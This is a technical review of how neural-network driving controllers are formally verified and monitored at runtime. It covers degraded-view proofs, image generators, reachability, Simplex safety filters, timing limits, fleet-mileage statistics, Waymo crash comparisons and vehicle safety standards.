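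The learned description weakens the guarantee. The verifier proves that the network never steers far left when the classifier detects a right bend and the monitor raises no alarm. This covers every actual right bend only if the classifier is right about every image, which Cheng and colleagues state as an assumption. Without it, they claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. If 10% of images show right bends and γ is 2%, the proof leaves out one in five images of right bends. The monitor may not flag these images, because their neuron values can be well inside the recorded limits.

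### Blending clear and degraded views

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use input regions with a single dimension. At each of many positions along a road, the driving simulator CARLA renders a clear image and a degraded one, from exactly the same camera position. The degraded image shows fog, night or low sun. The region is the straight line between the two:

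x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

All pixels change together as s rises, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands and excludes arbitrary combinations of pixel changes.

Ghalan and colleagues had abandoned three other ideas. A physical formula for fog reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to CARLA's. Real photographs of the same place in good and bad weather come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene change along with the weather. CARLA's rain varies randomly over time, so no single image can serve as the endpoint of the line.

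Two networks steer on a highway loop, and two steer on an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on images from all four conditions. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and each was trained to imitate a larger network that nobody verified. They control only the steering, while a separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), even on the highway.

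### From lane width to steering tolerance

A verifier can bound the steering, but the aim is to keep the car in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. If a steering error Δδ, in radians, persists for T seconds, the car moves sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed and L = 3.005 m is the distance between the axles. The time is squared because the error turns the car steadily, and the growing angle then carries it sideways faster and faster. With T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. Ghalan and colleagues write this tolerance as 0.0120 of the steering limit of 70 degrees.

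At each position, the verifier bounds how far the degraded view can move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. It splits the range of the degradation strength s into 16 intervals and applies the bound propagation method CROWN to each. Ghalan and colleagues then average the deviations along the route, counting left and right with opposite signs. The strength may differ at every position, and the proof succeeds if no choice of strengths can push the average beyond the tolerance.

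### What the proofs and the drives showed

Each network drove three laps in each condition, and the 16 combinations of network and condition are treated as separate cases. The proof is trivial in the four clear-weather cases, because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition. The table shows the other 12 cases and gives the car's greatest distance from the lane centre when it stayed in its lane.

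| Network | ReLU neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | 5,152 | 0.40 m, proof | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof |
| Highway, all conditions | 15,456 | 0.11 m, proof | 0.26 m, proof | 0.16 m, proof |
| Arterial, clear images only | 50,944 | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof |
| Arterial, all conditions | 101,888 | 0.59 m, no proof | 0.30 m, no proof | 0.67 m, proof |

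The proof results matched the driving results in ten of the 12 cases, including all five with a proof, in which the car stayed in its lane. In the other two, the arterial network trained on all conditions drove cleanly in fog and at night, but the limit was not proved. No single strength of either condition, applied to the whole road, breaks the limit. But Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strengths varying along the road that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Because these patterns violate the limit, no sound verifier could have proved that it holds.

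Such a pattern lets visibility jump roughly every 14 metres, always to the level that pushes the steering furthest in one direction. Real fog is patchy, but it doesn't vary like this. The lack of a proof in fog may still be a useful warning, because the car used almost 90% of its margin. When Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for the arterial road and tested them against a stricter driving standard, none passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

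They also stress how much one proof covers. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, while computing the bound takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. However, the average deviation is largest when the deviation at each position is largest, so the positions can be treated separately. Running the network 1,330 times, once for each strength at each position, would find the worst average among all 10¹³³ combinations. The bound's advantage over those runs is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

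### How far the agreement goes

Ghalan and colleagues chose T = 1.85 s based on the steering error at which laps on the highway began to leave the lane, so the six agreements on the highway partly reflect that fit. The arterial road is a fairer test because they kept the same value of T there, and they found four agreements out of six.

They report that every highway result holds over a 1.7-fold range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver. The arterial results are more sensitive to T. At T = 1.5 s, the tolerance would be 52% larger, and the patterns that exceeded the limit in fog and at night would both be within it.

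Averaging along the route can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a network steers wrongly by ten times the tolerance at 13 of the 133 positions and perfectly at the rest. Its average error is 0.98 times the tolerance, so it passes, but an error of ten times the tolerance takes the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds, according to the formula for y. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues adopted the average because networks that drove well had failed a limit on the error for the worst single image.

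The tolerance also allows the full 0.668 metres for the effect of the weather, which assumes that the car drives perfectly in clear conditions. The arterial network trained on all conditions already strays 0.40 metres from the centre in clear weather, so a proof of this kind doesn't imply that the car stays in its lane. In low sun, the car used its entire margin even though the network has a proof for that condition, while at night it used less than half without one.

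The most striking claim is that the method found failures between the test cases. It rests on the arterial network trained only on clear images:

| Condition | Deviation at full strength (tolerance = 1) | Largest deviation at any single strength | Strength s at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

Both cases would have passed a check at full strength alone, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the violations at intermediate strengths, but the car drove at full strength, where the computed deviation is within the tolerance, so a violation at s = 0.41 can't by itself explain why it left the lane. The cause must be something the calculation doesn't capture, which could be a short, large error that barely changes the average, or unfamiliar camera views once the car has drifted off its usual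 path. The highway case with low sun and clear-only training may be similar, because the car left its lane under uniform low sun, although only a pattern varying along the road broke the limit. Driving at the intermediate strengths would test whether the predicted failures are real, and Ghalan and colleagues leave that to future work.

A blend also differs from milder weather. In real fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance. If dense fog lets through 64% of the light from the road nearby and 4% from a bend about seven times as far away, fog half as dense lets through the square roots of these shares, 80% and 20%. A half-strength blend of the clear and dense-fog images shows 82% and 52%, so the distant bend is much clearer than it would be in the thinner fog. Similarly, a half-strength image of low sun is a double exposure of a lit road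 and a shaded one. A proof for every s covers all these blends, but only the two rendered images at the ends of each line represent actual weather.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Ghalan and colleagues bound the network's output for each image separately. Verifying a car's behavior over many steps requires an image for every state the car might reach. Cai and colleagues produce these images with a generator, a network that outputs what the camera would capture at a given distance. They combine the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network whose inputs are the car's state and a few numbers that vary the image.

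The test case is an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary one. Combinations of distance up to 60 metres and speed up to 30 m/s were divided into 10,000 cells. The analysis proved 2,669 cells safe, simulation found crashes in 3,463, and the other 3,868 were left undecided.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 cells safe and 3,464 unsafe, leaving none undecided. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. More than half of the proofs came from a method that works backwards from a crash to the states that could lead to it. Most of the unsafe cells are due more to the limits of braking than to poor control. Full braking in this model is 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the distances and speeds considered.

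The numbers that vary the picture in that generator have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained another generator whose extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. Using small colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe for every sun height and found 3,498 unsafe. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed. The proofs allow the sun's height to change at every 0.05-second step, so they cover more than any real drive requires.

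To make these proofs feasible, the researchers replaced the original distance-estimating network, which uses attention (the mechanism behind transformers), with a convolutional one. In a comparison with a limit of 10 hours of computing, they completed proofs for 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

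Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the image generator's extra inputs, so that each state produces exactly one image. In tests on a braking car and three simple control tasks, the computed bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has extra inputs. However, the proofs do not cover variation in lighting or weather. Even with this simplification, when the car's distance ranged only from 6 to 8 metres and its speed and braking strength could also vary, 55.55% of the starting conditions remained undecided after 800 seconds.

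All these proofs concern generated images. Akinwande and colleagues compared their generator's images with held-out images from CARLA and obtained a structural similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, while the earlier colour generator scored 0.49. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a generator to verify a steering network. They compress each image into eight numbers, take the region spanned by many compressed images with similar steering, and enlarge it slightly. A decoder turns any point in the region back into an image for the steering network. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks, for example, that the network never steers negative on images that call for positive steering.

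They tested two networks on five such properties. Both passed all five on unaltered images, and each proof took less than a second. The larger network, ResNet18, also passed all five when brightness varied between 60% and 140%, but failed two when it varied between 50% and 150%. The smaller one, NvidiaNet, failed one property even when brightness varied only between 80% and 120%.

These results depend on how Parameshwaran and Wang chose the images. They describe steering labels from the simulator's autopilot, but their formula selects images by the steering network's own output. If they followed the formula, they excluded from the region any images on which the network already steers the wrong way.

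*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on every image a camera could capture as it moves through a given range. It uses a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many blurred, coloured blobs, rather than a learned mapping from camera position to image. The bounds follow from the geometry, but they are only as accurate as the model of the scene.

### Bounding the perception error instead

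If a network estimates the vehicle's position from the image and a separate controller steers, a proof can leave out the images and assume a limit on the estimation error. The crosswind proof assumed a sensor error of at most 0.25. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the idea to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula controls the steering.

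Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on a test set of simulated runway images, then assumed that the errors took their worst values within set limits at every moment for 20 seconds. An aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway if the errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of those observed. With limits that cover 99.7%, the original controller is no longer safe, but some controllers with different settings are.

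Errors would exceed the limits on the remaining 0.32% of images, or about once every 30 seconds if the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent. The proof doesn't cover these larger errors, although a single one may do no harm. The limits also come from one set of simulated images, so they don't bound the errors in weather that the set leaves out.

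## Guarantees within the time limit of a control cycle

A proof completed before a car goes on sale can take more than 1,000 hours, as the braking proofs by Akinwande and colleagues did. But work done in the car, such as projecting an output onto its allowed set or checking a command for safety, must finish before the next command is due.

Control software runs in cycles, each time reading the sensors, computing a command and sending it to the brakes, motor or steering. Brosowsky's car-following controller had 0.1 seconds per cycle. A system works in real time if it always finishes before the cycle ends, whatever its average speed. Whether it can do so depends on its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given computer for any permitted input. Suppose a safety check usually takes 5 ms but takes 200 ms once in 10,000 cycles. Its average is still about 5 ms, but at ten cycles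 a second it misses its deadline about every 17 minutes.

A car at 30 m/s covers 3 metres in 100 ms, so a command that arrives 100 ms late may no longer be safe for the car's position. In the RSS formula for two cars at 30 m/s, raising the response time from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds increases the safe distance from 30 to 34.5 metres. At a gap of 32 metres, full braking therefore prevents a collision in the worst case if it starts on time, but not if it starts 100 ms late.

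Timing tests have the same weakness as tests on sampled inputs. The longest time in a million runs is a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires proven limits on how many operations the program can perform and how long each can take on the computer that runs it.

### Where each method does its computing

| Method | Work before the car drives | Work in each cycle | What determines the time per cycle |
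|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a trained network | Seconds to hundreds of hours | Running the network | Size of the network |
| Training that preserves a property, such as POLICE | Slower training | Running the network | Size of the network |
| Closed-form layer, such as clipping or HardNet | Training with the layer | One extra formula | Fixed number of operations |
| CAffNet and its lighter version | Training with the layer | Testing a list of candidate points | Length of the list |
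| Iterative projection, such as Πnet | Training with the layer | Repeated corrections | Number of rounds, which the designer sets |
| Solver that corrects each command | Designing the constraints | Optimising until the error is small | Difficulty of the current problem |
| Online reachability analysis | Modelling the vehicles | Computing where the vehicles could go | Current traffic, and how far ahead to look |

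A program that always performs the same operations takes nearly the same time in every cycle, which makes its worst-case running time easier to bound. Πnet stops after a fixed number of rounds, so its running time is predictable, but the remaining constraint violation varies. A solver that runs until the violation is below a tolerance takes a varying amount of time. Limiting its iterations to meet the deadline makes the remaining violation vary, as in Πnet.

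Online reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the car could reach in the next few seconds, then checks whether that set overlaps an obstacle. It resembles closed-loop verification, but starts from the car's current state instead of every state in a large region. The smaller starting set gives tighter bounds, so the car can drive less cautiously. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that give tight bounds for nonlinear systems usually take too much computation to run online. The paper calls it a major challenge to guarantee that such a calculation will finish on time on a vehicle's processor.

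One way to reduce the work is to check only the states that the system could reach soon. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for a neural certificate, a learned function that is meant to prove a controller safe. A monitor verifies the function for those states at runtime, rather than everywhere in advance. If the check fails, a fail-safe takes over before the system leaves the certified region. In the paper's case study, a satellite rendezvous, the check added little computation.

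A missed deadline need not be dangerous if the software already has a safe command ready. Jäger and colleagues describe designs that switch to a stored safe profile when an online check runs out of time. Then only the switch and the stored profile need a proven time limit. A slow check makes the car drive worse without making it unsafe.

### Measured running times

The table compares three constraint layers with solvers. The solvers in the first three rows correct commands or solve the optimisation problem that the network has learned to solve. In the last three rows the solver is OSQP, which is widely used for quadratic programs (problems of minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints). Half of the constraints in each optimisation problem are equalities and half are inequalities.

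| Layer and graphics processor | Problem | What the time covers | Layer | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet, V100 | Two obstacles, 2 outputs | Whole test set, mean of five runs | 2.71 ms | 579 ms |
| HardNet, V100 | 100 variables, 100 constraints | Whole test set, mean of five runs | 6.69 ms | 1,182 ms |
| CAffNet-Lite, V100 | Three obstacles, 2 outputs | Whole test set, mean of five runs | 11.3 s | 13.3–14.5 s |
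| Πnet, RTX 4090 | 100 variables, 100 constraints | One problem | Median 5.5 ms, longest 6.0 ms | Median 0.6 ms, longest 2.4 ms |
| Πnet, RTX 4090 | 1,000 variables, 1,000 constraints | One problem | Median 6.3 ms, longest 14.5 ms | Median 60 ms, longest 950 ms |
| Πnet, RTX 4090 | 1,000 variables, 1,000 constraints | 1,024 problems together | Median 0.28 s, longest 0.29 s | Median 62 s, longest 71 s |

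None of these figures is a proven worst case. Min and Azizan report averages over a whole test set for HardNet, as do Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) for CAffNet-Lite in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*. Dividing such a figure by the number of test inputs doesn't give the delay for one command, because a graphics processor handles many inputs at once. For Πnet, Grontas and colleagues report that a batch of 1,024 small problems takes 13 ms, or about 0.013 ms each, but a single small problem takes 5.5 ms. The single-problem figure is the relevant one for a car, which needs one command at a time.

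Grontas and colleagues also report the longest times they measured. On the large problems, OSQP's median of 60 ms fits within a 100 ms cycle, and three-quarters of its runs took at most 62 ms. But one run took 950 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s would travel 28.5 metres. Πnet's longest time was 14.5 ms. On the small problems, however, OSQP was about nine times as fast as Πnet and never took more than 2.4 ms. A solver can therefore be fast enough for a controller with a few outputs. These times come from a powerful workstation, and OSQP solved each problem more accurately than Πnet did.

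CAffNet-Lite, the reduced version of CAffNet, considers only single constraints and groups as large as the number of outputs. With two outputs there are no group sizes in between, so both versions test the same candidates, and their times in the obstacle test are almost identical (11.30 and 11.34 seconds). With three outputs and 20 constraints, CAffNet-Lite would consider 1,160 groups instead of 1,350. Zhao and colleagues report that it saved time on a simulated aircraft with three control inputs, though the original version reached a lower cost after the same number of training passes.

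The lighter layer took 15–22% less time than the solver-based filters in the obstacle test, a much smaller advantage than HardNet's. HardNet took 7.0 seconds in the same test, but its outputs violated about 3% of the constraints because the test had more constraints than its formula allows. Clipping a single acceleration command takes only two comparisons.

### Runtime monitors and safety filters

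A runtime monitor is a program that checks the car's state or commands while it drives. A safety filter also replaces any command that fails the check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers have applied one such design, the Simplex architecture, to autonomous driving. It combines a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one that serves as the fallback. In each cycle:

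1. The unverified controller, such as a large neural network, proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still bring the car to safety from that state, the module approves the command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control until the car is well within the safe region.

Safety follows by induction, as in the car-following proof. If the car starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, and the module approves only commands that lead to other such states, the fallback can always recover. Other filters keep the network in control but solve a small quadratic program to find the command closest to the network's that satisfies a barrier constraint.

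The main advantage of a filter is that the proof doesn't involve the network, so the network can be any size, and developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. A constraint layer shares this advantage, but a filter can also run as separate software on a separate computer, so a fault in the network's code won't necessarily disable the filter.

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex controller for a small delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed in advance the states from which each fallback controller can recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. On the robot, the decision module only has to look up whether the predicted state is among them. This check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms in the slowest measured case, which is about 8% of the 50 ms control period.

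Tests on the robot also show how much the guarantee depends on the model of the vehicle. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the proof's equations, predicting one control period ahead was enough, even when the researchers reversed the unverified controller's steering. The physical robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres from the path with the same one-step prediction, because the equations leave out effects such as wheel slip. Jäger and colleagues found in a more realistic simulation that predicting ten periods ahead worked better. With this longer prediction, either fallback controller alone kept the physical robot within 1 metre of the path in all 86 interventions. When the module could switch between the two, three of 43 interventions exceeded that limit, by up to 11 centimetres. The evidence for the longer prediction comes from tests, and the original proof doesn't cover the robot's actual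 motion.

### The case against filters

A filter needs a fallback that works from every state the car may enter. Braking to a stop, a natural choice, may be unsafe on ice or in front of a fast-approaching lorry. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a monitor must allow for delays in sensing, computing and braking and act before the safety margin runs out, because the car may have no time to plan a new path. If these delays total 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 9 metres before the fallback takes effect.

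Interventions can also be abrupt. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes in the state may switch the filter on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the brakes and steering. The Simplex controller on the delivery robot reduces this switching by returning control to the network only once the robot is well inside the region. Blending the two controllers' commands would be smoother but harder to prove safe, because if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average may steer straight into it.

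Min and Azizan object that a network trained without the filter can't learn to plan around its corrections. Zhao and colleagues found that the filter's tuning also matters. A barrier constraint includes a number that sets how quickly the vehicle may approach a boundary. With a poor value, their filter was so cautious that the vehicle never reached its goal, and the cost was 1,095. A good value reduced the cost to 379. CAffNet-Lite, which learned the number together with the controller, averaged a cost of 226, although its results varied widely between training runs.

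This objection is strongest when developers add the filter after training. If the filter runs inside the simulator during training, the network can learn from the results of its actions, even if no gradient passes through the filter. The network in Brosowsky's car-following experiment learned this way with separate clipping code.

Filters and constraint layers also share some weaknesses. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if it represents the physical situation correctly. A radar that misses a car can cause errors in the network, the layer and the monitor at once. A layer also needs a fallback for states in which no command is allowed.

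A system can use both approaches. A constraint layer helps the network learn to drive well within its limits, and a separate program can check each command and replace any that fails. The check also catches rounding errors, early stopping in an iterative layer and bugs in the layer's code. If the program used its own sensors to compute A and b, it could catch some measurement errors too.

### Choosing from plans verified in advance

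Some motion planners are generative models, which can produce many different paths for the same situation. These models often have millions of parameters, but *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit for verifying a neural controller in a closed loop at a few hundred neurons. The paper's method, SaGe-MP, therefore verifies the paths instead of the planner.

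Before deployment, the planner generates a path, and a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons learns to steer the vehicle along such paths. A verifier computes every position the vehicle could reach while following that path, for a range of starting states and disturbances. If all these positions avoid the obstacles and the final ones are at the goal, the path goes into a library. In the main tests, computing the reachable positions took between 52 seconds and 36 minutes per path on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090.

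During operation, the large planner proposes a path, but the vehicle follows the nearest verified path in the library. An error in the planner can therefore change which verified path the vehicle takes, but can't make it follow an unverified one. In a test with a vision-language model as the planner, the vehicle was safe in only 16% of 50 trials when it followed the model's paths directly. SaGe-MP certified the stored paths as safe for every starting state in the chosen set.

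For comparison, Nath and colleagues tested a learned safety filter on a simulated wheeled robot. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs were safe, which they attribute to enforcing the filter's safety condition only at sampled states during training. A filter provides a guarantee only if its safety condition has been proved.

A small library is safe but may not contain a path close to the one the planner wants. Nath and colleagues prove a bound for vehicles without random disturbances. If the planner generates a path sufficiently close to the desired one with probability p, then sampling

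C ≥ ln(1/α)/p

paths gives a probability of at least 1 − α that the library contains a close match, provided that paths near the desired one pass verification. For p = 0.05 and α = 0.01, 93 samples are enough, which would take about 2.6 hours at 100 seconds each. A rare emergency manoeuvre with p = 0.0001 would need about 46,000 samples and 53 days, unless many computers shared the work. Developers would do better to add such manoeuvres to the library deliberately.

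The other difficulty is checking safety when obstacles change. Nath and colleagues' method checks stored reachable sets against a new arrangement of obstacles in 122 ms on average. That is fast enough for occasional replanning but longer than a 100 ms control cycle, so the vehicle needs a safe path to follow during the check. It also needs a fallback in case the check rejects every stored path. The tests used wheeled robots and quadcopters among fixed obstacles, and a car would also have to account for moving traffic.

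### A neural network as the verifier

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) speeds up online reachability by training a network to imitate it. The classical tool NNV computed one million training examples, each pairing a range of car states and commands with the range of states the car could reach one time step later. The network, called a neural operator, predicts the second range from the first. Repeating the prediction gives a range for each later step, and the software checks these ranges against the road edges and other cars. If a command fails this check, the car brakes at 3 m/s².

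For a single car, the operator averaged 0.099 seconds per step and NNV averaged 10.25 seconds. Even the operator takes about half a second for five steps, but the simulated car in the demonstration receives a new command every 0.2 seconds.

The approximation also removes the method's guarantee. After one step, the operator's range covered on average 98.6% of the area of possible positions that NNV had computed, and after five steps it covered 95.1%. Suppose NNV computes that the front of the car could be anywhere from 20 to 22 metres ahead, while the operator predicts 20 to 21.9 metres. If a stationary car is 21.95 metres ahead, the operator approves a command that NNV would reject. The operator is therefore not sound, in the sense used for verifiers, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may occasionally misjudge safety.

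In 200 random tests, half with one car and half with two, the operator and NNV classified the same commands as safe. If the tests are representative, this shows with 95% confidence that their classifications differ in fewer than 1.5% of cases. NNV's ranges may be wider than necessary, so the missing 5% may contain no position that the car could reach, but nobody has proved this. The emergency braking is also unverified, so rejecting a command doesn't ensure the car is safe.

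Engineers could restore the guarantee by proving a bound on the operator's error for every permitted input and widening its predicted range by that bound. This would require them to verify the operator itself, a transformer-style network with eight blocks. A learned component is easier to trust if it only guides a sound calculation. For example, a network could suggest the slopes α for α-CROWN. A poor suggestion might make the car brake unnecessarily, but it could not lead to a false proof.

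## What safety evidence for driving requires

A proof about a network's output covers one part of a car, but a company that wants to run driverless cars needs evidence about the whole vehicle in traffic. The most direct evidence is a long record of driving without serious crashes. Because serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, a short crash-free record is weak evidence about how often they will happen.

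### How far a test fleet would have to drive

In the United States, 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is one death per 91 million miles (146 million km). At an average of 30 mph, a controller that issues ten commands a second would issue about 110 billion commands over that distance. If only one command in a billion were dangerous, there would still be about 110 dangerous commands for every death in ordinary traffic. Most of them might do no harm, but a network that usually stays within its limits could easily be worse than a human driver.

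By the 3/N rule, a fleet must drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 431 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, because it would average three deaths over that distance.

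Small improvements take far longer to show. Over a distance in which ordinary traffic would produce n deaths, chance alone moves the count by roughly √n. For 95% confidence, the fleet's count must be about 1.645√n below n. A fleet that is 20% safer expects 0.2n fewer deaths, so

0.2n = 1.645√n, which gives n ≈ 68.

Ordinary traffic produces 68 deaths in about 6.2 billion miles. A fleet covering 5 million miles a week would need 24 years to drive that far, and would then have only about an even chance of passing.

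The result depends on the roads used for comparison. In 2025 there were 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.52 in Mississippi, so the required distance without a death would be 526 million miles in Massachusetts and 197 million in Mississippi. The required distance also increases as traffic becomes safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a national rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would increase the distance from 272 million miles to 303 million, though the rate is usually lower in the first quarter than in the rest of the year.

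Ghalan and colleagues cite a much-quoted estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for motorway driving. It rests on these assumptions:

- Human drivers on German motorways have one fatal accident per 662 million km.
- Accidents are independent of one another and follow a Poisson distribution.
- The automated car is about twice as safe as human drivers.
- A car no safer than human drivers should have at most a 5% chance of passing.
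- The automated car should have about a 50% chance of passing.

Under these assumptions, the car has to drive ten times the average distance human drivers cover between fatal accidents, with no more than five fatal accidents. (The exact Poisson factor is about 10.5, which would give 7.0 billion km.) Allowing no fatal accidents cuts the requirement to 2 billion km, but the car must then be 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have an even chance of driving that far without one. On German roads as a whole, where human drivers averaged 210 million km between fatal accidents, ten times that distance is 2.1 billion km. The required distance therefore depends on the roads and the number of accidents allowed, and it falls quickly if the car is much safer than a human driver.

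### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same during testing. In a smaller example from a University of York article on testing, 11.6 million km without a collision are enough to argue for an average of 3.85 million km between collisions. According to the article, every change to the driving function or its environment restarts the count of collision-free kilometres.

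Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks. Each release covers 20 million miles, in which ordinary traffic would produce 0.22 deaths on average. A release four times as deadly as human drivers would have a 41% chance of finishing its four weeks without a death.

Discarding all earlier driving evidence is too strict after a small change, such as a correction to one map. But the driving record can't show how much of that evidence still applies, and a retrained network may behave differently anywhere in its input region. Retraining also invalidates a proof about the old weights, but a verifier can check the new weights without more driving.

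Waymo pools the crashes from all its software releases because each release drives too few miles to assess separately. It evaluates every new release against approval guidelines before deployment, and later uses the pooled crash record to check whether this approval process works.

### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

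| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is very probably at least 85% below the human rate. Waymo obtained this strong evidence in a few hundred million miles because the difference is so large and serious injuries are more common than deaths.

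Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. At the national rate, ordinary traffic would have about three deaths over the same distance.

The comparison covers surface streets, not motorways, in five metropolitan areas without much snow. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day. The figures for human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison shows that the cars improve on existing traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver.

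An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher.

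The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits these results to the vehicles studied. Other companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

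### What the standards require of a learned component

Four documents shape most safety work on automated cars, and none of them requires a formal proof about a neural network.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous development must be. For conventional software, the standard recommends but does not require formal verification at the two highest of its four levels. Neural networks fit the standard poorly because a network can steer the car off the road even when every weight and chip is as designed. Ghalan and colleagues note that ISO 26262 depends on engineers being able to list the ways a component can fail.

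ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera losing the lane in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the number they don't know about, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An output guarantee can help by ruling out one kind of behaviour under every condition in its input region, but it can't show that the developers have found all the conditions that matter.

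ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety requirements and data for AI components in road vehicles, and the argument that those components are safe. UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous product and centres on a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. Under both documents, a proof can serve as evidence, but the developer still has to explain why the proved property matters and why the proof's assumptions hold on the road.

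### The rules in late 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations in Geneva adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. It adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries in a 1998 agreement write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries in a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals of a vehicle type.

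The proposed Global Technical Regulation, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor their cars after deployment. According to a March UN session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, gives the benchmark as at least the safety of a competent human driver. That is stricter than the benchmark in Waymo's comparison, which is average traffic. A proof could support the safety case, but it would not replace the required tests.

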